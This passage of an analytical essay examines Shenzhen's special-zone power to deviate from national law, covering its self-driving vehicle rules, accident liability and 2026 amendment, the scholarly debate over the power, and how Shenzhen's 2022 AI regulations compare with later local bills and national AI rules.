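The clearest deviation from national law concerns which cars companies may sell. Under the national Road Traffic Safety Law, a company that sells a car model without the national authorities' permission loses the cars and can face a fine of three to five times their value. Article 5 of Shenzhen's vehicle regulations lets companies sell a self-driving car if it is on either the national product list or a list kept by the city. Police can then register it for use on the road. Article 57 sets a fine of the same size, but only for cars on neither list. A company that sells a car listed only by the city therefore complies with Shenzhen's regulations but violates the national law.

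The city has a good argument that it kept to the national law's basic principle that someone must check a car's safety before the public can buy it. A manufacturer that applies for the city list has to pass a review by the industry department and tests at a recognised laboratory, and the car has to meet a Shenzhen standard. The city can also restrict where and how people use the car. The deviation applies only within Shenzhen, so national law applies again if the car crosses into neighbouring Dongguan.

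#### Cars without drivers

The rules on driverless operation are harder to classify. The Road Traffic Safety Law requires drivers to hold a licence and does not mention driverless cars. One can read this as a gap in the law, or as a ban, since the law assumes that every car has a driver. If it is a ban, an ordinary regulation could not have allowed driverless cars. With the SEZ power, Shenzhen did not have to decide which reading was right. The 2022 version allowed only fully automated cars to operate without a driver, and only in areas that the traffic police had marked out.

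#### Who pays after a crash

Under the Civil Code, if a borrowed or rented car causes an accident for which its side is responsible, the person using it pays, and the owner pays only for the owner's own fault. Shenzhen's regulations instead make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay, who can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm.

The Civil Code and Shenzhen's rule will usually give the same result for a robotaxi company that owns its cars. They can differ if a woman lends her self-driving car to a friend and it hits a cyclist while driving itself. The Civil Code seems to make the friend pay, as the user, while Shenzhen's rule makes the owner pay. Arguably, though, the Civil Code's drafters never decided who "uses" a car that drives itself, in which case Shenzhen has only filled a gap.

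The choice between an owner and a user may be the regulations' weakest point legally. The Legislation Law reserves basic civil institutions for national statutes, and Wang notes that SEZ regulations cannot cover reserved matters. It is debatable whether this choice counts as a basic civil institution.

#### The 2026 amendment

Shenzhen's legislators amended the regulations on 25 May 2026, effective 1 July. According to the amending decision, highly automated cars can now also run without a driver, though most must keep manual controls. Driverless cars must still stay in the areas the police have marked out.

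Liability for accidents changed accordingly. A highly automated car previously had to have a driver, who was liable. Now its owner or manager is liable if the car was driving itself. The driver of a conditionally automated car remains liable even when the system is on. The same division applies to traffic offences, but an owner punished for a car's offence gets no penalty points on their driving licence.

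The city may now open all its roads to tests and trial services, whereas the earlier text provided for opening selected districts. It can also test cars of the same model and system in batches. Manufacturers and sellers must describe a car's functions truthfully.

The amendment kept the city product list but otherwise brought Shenzhen closer to national rules. Legislators replaced the city's own definitions of the three types of car with references to national standards. National rules on road tests now fill any gaps in the city's testing provisions.

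### The dispute over the power

Chinese lawyers have argued about the zones' power since shortly after Shenzhen received it. Wang quotes a 1993 article in which the jurist Xie Huaishi objected that zones were developing their own law apart from national legislation. In 2015 another scholar, Pang Ling, proposed abolishing the power to deviate, arguing that it seriously damaged the unity of the legal system. A milder criticism is that the power has largely achieved its purpose, now that the rest of China has opened up.

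Zhang Qianfan (张千帆, 2007) took a more favourable view of local experiments in *宪法变通与地方试验*. Scholars had been debating "benign violations of the constitution", meaning reforms that broke its text but turned out well. Zhang had long opposed excusing them, since the central authorities could easily amend the constitution first. But many reforms begin locally, and a city cannot amend the constitution or a national law. Zhang concluded that the constitution should guarantee everyone a minimum of rights and leave local governments free to experiment above it. His argument applies to local governments in general, so it does not explain why Shenzhen should have more freedom than Chengdu.

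Sun Ying (孙莹) and Xiao Diwen (肖棣文) argue in *法制统一与分级治理* (2023) that Beijing deliberately reviews local legislation more strictly in some places than in others. This gives some places more room to experiment and keeps the risks manageable, since a failed experiment in one city does limited damage. The weakness of this defence is that it depends on somebody reviewing the results, and Wang had found no case in which a supervising body annulled a deviation.

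#### Wang's proportionality test

Wang rejects the argument that every deviation is unconstitutional. Wang argues that legal unity is a principle legislators can weigh against the constitution's commitment to reform, and proposes weighing them with a proportionality test, which courts more often use to judge limits on people's rights. Under this test, a deviation must be capable of serving reform and must harm legal unity no more than other measures that would work about as well. Its benefits must also justify the remaining harm.

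Wang thinks this balance has shifted. In the early 1980s China had few laws to unify, but by 2010 its leaders could announce that a complete legal system was in place. Deviations from national law now do more harm, and a power that a few coastal areas hold indefinitely risks becoming a local privilege, since residents of other cities have no comparable way to escape an outdated statute.

Wang would therefore require a zone to study a deviation in advance, explain its reasons when filing it, limit it to about five years and evaluate it before it expires. The zone would recommend successful rules to the national legislature and drop the others. In the longer term, Wang favours something like the French system, in which any local authority can apply to try a temporary exception to national law, though adopting such a system would require amending China's constitution.

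China already has a narrower tool of this kind, because since 2015 the Legislation Law has let the national legislature suspend particular provisions in chosen places for a limited time. Shenzhen's reform plan uses both such suspensions and the city's general lawmaking power. The city could rely on its general power for AI and driverless vehicles, but the 2020 list of reforms required the NPC Standing Committee's authorisation before the city could make it easier to transfer certain idle industrial land.

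#### Pudong and Hainan

The powers that Shanghai and Hainan received in June 2021 sharpened the dispute. Hainan's free trade port regulations can cover only trade, investment and related administration, but unlike Shenzhen's, they can deal with matters reserved for national law if the NPC Standing Committee or the State Council approves them first. Hainan must also give reasons for its deviations, whereas Shenzhen only has to describe its own. Shanghai's regulations for Pudong are not limited to particular subjects, and Shanghai must report where they depart from the rules of national ministries as well as from laws and administrative regulations.

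Wang counts 13 regulations made under Hainan's new power and six under Shanghai's by the end of February 2022. Wang doubts that China needed these new kinds of regulation, since the Standing Committee could have given Shanghai the same power as the SEZs, and Hainan already had an SEZ power that partly overlapped the new one. But Wang sees the grants as a possible step towards giving every locality the same chance.

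Shanghai, which also has both kinds of power, made its AI regulations under its ordinary power, then used its Pudong power for rules on driverless cars in November 2022. Shenzhen used its special power for both subjects, partly because its ordinary power was narrow.

This supports the critics who say that zones use the power for ordinary legislation. Shenzhen did not need the right to contradict national law to pass the AI Regulations, and a longer list of subjects on which cities may legislate would have met most of its need. The regulations also did little harm to legal unity, since they hardly deviate from existing law. By using the special power, the city avoided needing Guangdong's approval, though an extra check by the province might have been useful for a regulation with so many unclear duties.

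The vehicle regulations are better evidence that the power still has a purpose. National law blocked a new product, and the city could allow it without waiting for a new statute. The regulations would probably pass the first part of Wang's test, but they have no expiry date and don't require an evaluation. Under Wang's five-year limit, the city product list would expire in August 2027 unless Shenzhen could show that the list had worked.

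## What followed in Shenzhen and across China, 2023 to 2026

### Scenario lists in practice

Shenzhen has carried out the scenario lists more visibly than any other part of the AI Regulations. Shenzhen Daily's *AI reshaping daily life in Shenzhen* (2024) reports that the city published 26 scenarios in May 2023 and 15 more five months later. They included medical care, manufacturing, parking, weather forecasting and the "low-altitude economy" (businesses such as drone delivery).

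The newspaper expected ten more scenarios in 2024, but Wang Jingli (2025), in *SZ powers AI ecosystem*, put that year's total at nearly 200. The city may have added scenarios faster than expected, or the two may have counted different things. A scenario can be as broad as care for the elderly or as narrow as watching beaches for people who stay during a typhoon, so the totals are a poor measure of how much AI the city uses.

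The fourth list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, which the city compiled after October 2024, has 50 scenarios for government bodies alone. Entries describe the task and give the name and phone number of an official whom companies can call. Many also set targets:

- The traffic police want AI to handle phone calls about incidents, with fewer than 15% of callers asking for a person.
- The health insurance office wants to halve the 18,000 questions a month that reach the city's hotline.
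- Labour arbitrators hope to read case files and draft awards 30% faster.
- Two hospitals want software that checks patient records, and expect it to cut medical disputes by more than 90%.

The last target is hard to believe, because a complete record may settle an argument about what a doctor did but won't prevent the doctor's mistakes. The hospitals also give no starting figure. One of the few entries with a result is about software that checks building designs. The city had used the software on 377 projects by October 2024.

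A later list, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, adds 50 government scenarios and describes many as suitable for other cities to copy. For example, hospitals would use AI to check the quality of a scanned tissue slide in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, and more than 5,000 pathology departments across China could then adopt the tool. The list uses the language of "trial first", but the city made these predictions before building the tools. Another entry proposes software that would check the city government's rules against higher law and flag possible problems. If the city later extends it to SEZ regulations, as the entry suggests it could, the software would need to recognise that some conflicts with national law are lawful in Shenzhen.

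Some AI systems were already in use by mid-2024. Shenzhen Daily reports that the city had more than 100 AI cleaning machines, most visibly street-sweeping robots. A hospital's system for questioning patients before they saw a doctor handled 137,300 consultations in a six-month trial, with an accuracy of 87%. The newspaper does not explain what counted as accurate, but at that rate the system got about 18,000 consultations wrong. The city's intermediate court used AI to help file 291,000 cases and produce 11,600 first drafts in about half a year. The court developed its own system, so this is not an example of a company finding a customer through a published list.

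### The legislature's inspection

The city's people's congress has inspected how officials apply the AI Regulations. An official of its planning and budget committee described the findings in *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026), a survey of local AI lawmaking in the state news weekly Liaowang. The inspectors found that the city had, to some extent, paid more attention to publishing scenarios than to putting them into use. They recommended more varied scenarios and better support for them.

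The criticism is believable, partly because it comes from the body that passed the law and had reason to praise it. But the official did not say how many scenarios had led to a working product, and also said that AI was producing clear benefits in government services, city management and the courts.

According to the official, the city took up the recommendations in its later "AI pioneer city" policies. These include a March 2025 action plan with a target of more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026. Shenzhen's legislators also revised the city's regulations on small businesses, effective 1 November 2026. Southern Metropolis Daily's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！深圳修法护航中小企业* (2026) reports that the industry department must now give small firms priority, other things being equal, when it offers chances to test and demonstrate AI in real settings. This goes further than publishing a list, because a start-up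 with a good product often lacks a first customer.

### The unfinished parts

Liaowang's account of the inspection does not cover the ethics committee in Article 65 or the detailed supervision measures that Article 66 left to the city government, so it does not show whether Shenzhen has created either.

A legal database's April 2024 copy of the AI Regulations shows the original text in force. The city government does not appear to be in a hurry to change it. Fan Yijun (樊怡君, 2026), in *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录*, lists the 13 bills the government planned to send to legislators in 2026. Six would amend existing regulations, but none would amend the AI Regulations. A revision could still be among 17 reserve projects, which Fan does not name.

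None of the nine government rules in the same plan is about supervising AI, though one deals with opening public data, which Article 31 required in 2022 without a deadline. Shenzhen also planned new SEZ regulations to promote brain-computer interfaces. The city seems more willing to write laws for new technologies than to work out the details of laws it has already passed, although it did amend its vehicle regulations in May 2026.

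### Eight more places write AI laws

For more than three years after Shenzhen and Shanghai legislated, local AI lawmaking was fairly quiet. In 2026 two provinces and six cities took up bills of their own:

| Place | Latest known stage | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Public comment over by mid-October; first reading expected soon | Ordinary, provincial |
| Jiangsu | Provincial congress due to vote in early 2027 | Ordinary, provincial |
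| Guangzhou | Third reading and vote planned for October; still to come on 17 October | Ordinary, city |
| Hangzhou | Public comment over by mid-October; first reading expected soon | Ordinary, city |
| Nanjing | First reading on 29–30 June; second still to come in mid-October | Ordinary, city |
| Suzhou | Issued, as reported on 11 November | Ordinary, city |
| Wuxi | At first reading stage; second still to come in mid-October | Ordinary, city |
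| Xiamen | Second reading on 21 October | SEZ |

Suzhou's regulation is the first local one in Jiangsu devoted to AI, according to Cailian Press's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026). The province's own bill has not yet passed. The provincial congress's standing committee heard a report on the bill at the session that opened on 30 November, and voted on 2 December to send it to the full congress. Yangtze Evening Post's *江苏省十四届人大常委会第二十六次会议闭幕* (2026) also reports that the committee approved a batch of city regulations that day but does not list them, so Nanjing's or Wuxi's may already have passed.

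Xiamen is the only one of the eight to use SEZ lawmaking power. In Xiamen Daily's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026), a local legislative official describes the bill as using the zone's advantage in trying things first. But its measures, such as cheaper computing power and housing help for AI specialists, closely resemble what the other cities propose under their ordinary powers.

The experience of those other cities also weakens one explanation for Shenzhen's choice in 2022. The list of subjects for ordinary city regulations does not mention industry or technology, but Suzhou has issued an AI regulation and four more cities are trying to. Provinces apparently read the list broadly, perhaps by treating AI as part of "urban construction and management". Shenzhen might therefore have been able to pass an ordinary AI regulation with Guangdong's approval.

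If Guangdong adopts its bill, companies in Shenzhen will have to follow two AI regulations. Where the two conflict, Shenzhen's can prevail within the city as a valid deviation from the provincial one.

### What the new bills borrow

Two ideas from 2022 recur in the new bills. Liaowang reports that the bills keep the two tracks of supervision, with the lighter one for medium- and low-risk AI. They also grade risk mainly by how AI is used, so a model that recommends films could fall into a different grade from one that recommends drug doses, even if the two are technically alike.

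The other is the scenario list, which Guangzhou's bill covers in more detail than Article 43, as Yangcheng Evening News's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026) explains. The city would have to publish a list every year with each scenario's conditions of use, application procedure, responsible body and time limit.

Nanjing's difficulties resemble those that Shenzhen's inspectors found. In Yu, Xu and Xiao (2026), *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业*, the city's industry bureau says many new products still cannot find a suitable use, even though specialised agencies are working on the problem. Xiamen's answer is to station AI "special commissioners" in government departments and industrial parks, where they would help plan scenarios and give technical advice. This might work better than another list, because a hospital manager may know that queues are too long but not what kind of software to ask for.

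Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) says Jiangsu drew on the experience of Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places to define the AI industry, because national law had no definition.

### What the new bills add

Large language models were not yet widely known when Shenzhen passed its AI regulations. Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou now propose requiring companies that provide generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to take technical measures against illegal content, review what their systems produce and have a procedure for emergencies.

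Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow trials, within set limits, of innovative products whose risks are still uncertain. Article 44 of Shenzhen's regulations covers only low-risk products, which least need a trial to establish their safety. But because Nanjing and Hangzhou are using ordinary lawmaking powers, they cannot waive any requirement of national law for their trials.

Jiangsu's bill would impose a stronger duty to explain algorithms than Shenzhen's Article 71. It covers decisions in fields such as public administration, health care, finance and justice that may affect a person's rights or the public interest. The provider would have to give an affected person an understandable explanation on request. The patient in the triage example could ask why she waited three hours, whereas under Article 71 she could expect only a general explanation for the public.

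The Personal Information Protection Law already lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights, but the duty to explain falls on whoever handles their data. Jiangsu would place a duty on the AI provider. That duty might also help when software only influences a decision, as in the triage case, where a nurse makes the final decision.

Hangzhou's bill contains the most direct response to fears about jobs. The city would act against malicious layoffs in AI's name and attempts to evade labour protections. It would also have to prepare training and re-employment support for people whose work AI replaces. Chinese labour law already limits the grounds for dismissal, so the layoff clause may mainly give officials a reason to look more closely when a company blames AI. Both Hangzhou and Nanjing would have labour officials monitor how AI affects employment.

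Much of the rest promotes newer parts of the industry. Several bills support "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI for work that would otherwise need employees. Guangdong and Hangzhou have clauses on the "token economy". Tokens are small units of data, such as parts of words, that models process and providers often charge for. Jiangsu's bill would explore trading in them. Hangzhou also has a chapter on open-source AI, an area that a city official told Liaowang lacked clear legal rules.

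### The rules from Beijing

Local legislators mostly promoted AI, while national regulators wrote rules for companies. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a series of these rules, which began in 2021 with recommendation algorithms and later covered deep synthesis, generative AI and systems that imitate human companions.

The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after Shenzhen's regulations. Companies whose public services can shape opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. China Briefing reports that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, by the end of 2025. A Shenzhen company that launches a chatbot must therefore complete a set national procedure. Article 72 of the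 city's regulations also requires it to assess risks, but with no set method or penalty.

National departments have also issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI, a task Shenzhen had assigned to its proposed committee. A deputy to Nanjing's people's congress, who is also a company executive, still wants a local body and asked that the city's bill create an ethics committee to review major public projects in advance.

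The national counterpart to graded supervision is still a draft. On 15 July 2026 the secretariat of the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a method for grading the risks of AI applications. Developers and operators would classify an application by its setting, task, and level of capability and autonomy. They would then combine the probability of harm with its severity to choose one of five risk levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". If different standards give different levels, the strictest would apply.

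The triage tool's setting is health care and its task is decision support. The maker would estimate how often the tool might rank a patient too low and how badly that patient could suffer. Even a small chance of death could produce a high grade. Some of these estimates would be difficult, but the company would at least know which ones to make, which Article 66 does not specify.

China still had no comprehensive AI law in mid-October 2026. Liaowang reports that the central authorities were speeding up work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. People it interviewed wanted national law to state that AI has no legal personality and to divide liability among its providers, deployers and users. They also wanted rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output. These subjects are poorly suited to local experiments because a model trained in Hangzhou may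 harm someone in Chengdu.

### Testing the trial-first model

The central government gave Shenzhen a mandate in the 2020 reform plan, but the plan didn't specify what the experiment should test. In the company registration reform, officials could compare the number of new businesses before and after the change, but for AI, nobody had decided in advance how to measure success.

The available figures do not show whether the regulations worked. Wang Jingli reports that Shenzhen's core AI industry reached 38.7 billion yuan at the end of 2023, up 12.1% in a year, with 2,267 AI companies. AI was booming worldwide at the time, so it is impossible to say how much the regulations contributed. Comparisons with other cities are not much help either, because the cities are probably counting different things. Xiamen, a much smaller city, puts its core AI industry at more than 55 billion yuan in 2026,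 and Nanjing claims over 300 billion for "related" industries. The legislature's inspection is the closest thing to an evaluation, but it looked at whether officials were carrying out the regulations, not at what effect the regulations had.

Other places have clearly copied parts of Shenzhen's regulations, but it is less clear that they did so because of the results. Shanghai adopted similar rules before there were any results to study. The other eight bills came after national regulators had written rules for generative AI and the State Council had launched its "AI+" campaign to spread the technology through the economy. Local officials therefore had good reasons to legislate in 2026 whether or not Shenzhen's law had achieved anything.

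The evidence for Shenzhen's influence is weakest at the last stage of the model, national adoption. When the city released its draft in 2021, China Briefing suggested that it might help to set national AI standards. In its 2026 account of the draft grading standard, China Briefing places the standard among the standards committee's own earlier guides and does not mention Shenzhen. Both drafts use graded risk, but the European Commission's 2021 proposal had already made that idea familiar.

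With scenario lists, by contrast, national policy seems to have influenced Shenzhen. The Shenzhen official quoted in Liaowang says six national ministries encouraged regular lists in 2022, and that the city made them a legal duty that year. Shenzhen listed loss of control as a risk in its 2021 draft and then removed it, but the national standards committee added it to its own safety framework in September 2025.

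#### Do local laws lead or follow?

Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Liaowang that local legislators are exploring approaches for national laws. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor there, argues that when several places independently arrive at similar rules, those rules show a degree of consensus that national lawmakers can use. Wen sees the 2022 regulations as an effort to establish the industry and the new bills as an attempt to shape a whole "intelligent economy".

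Alternatively, national regulators may set the binding rules while local legislators compile them. Liaowang also provides evidence for this view, reporting that the new bills combine existing requirements on security assessment, ethical review, algorithm filing and content labels. This weakens Wen's argument from consensus, because similar bills may share a national source. Tsai and Lin's more general account of nationwide coordination under Xi also fits this view.

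Legal rank alone does not explain the copying, because the generative AI measures are departmental rules, which do not automatically outrank local regulations. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council considers the matter first and can decide in favor of the local regulation. Local legislators could in theory test this, but they have little to gain from challenging a national regulator that local companies depend on.

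The rival reading fits generative AI best, while Zhang's fits subjects that national regulators have done less on, such as open-source software and layoffs. Hangzhou's layoff clause would be a fairer test of the trial-first model than anything in Shenzhen's regulations. Officials could count complaints and dismissals before and after the clause takes effect, and the clause would be easy to recognise if it later appeared in a national law.
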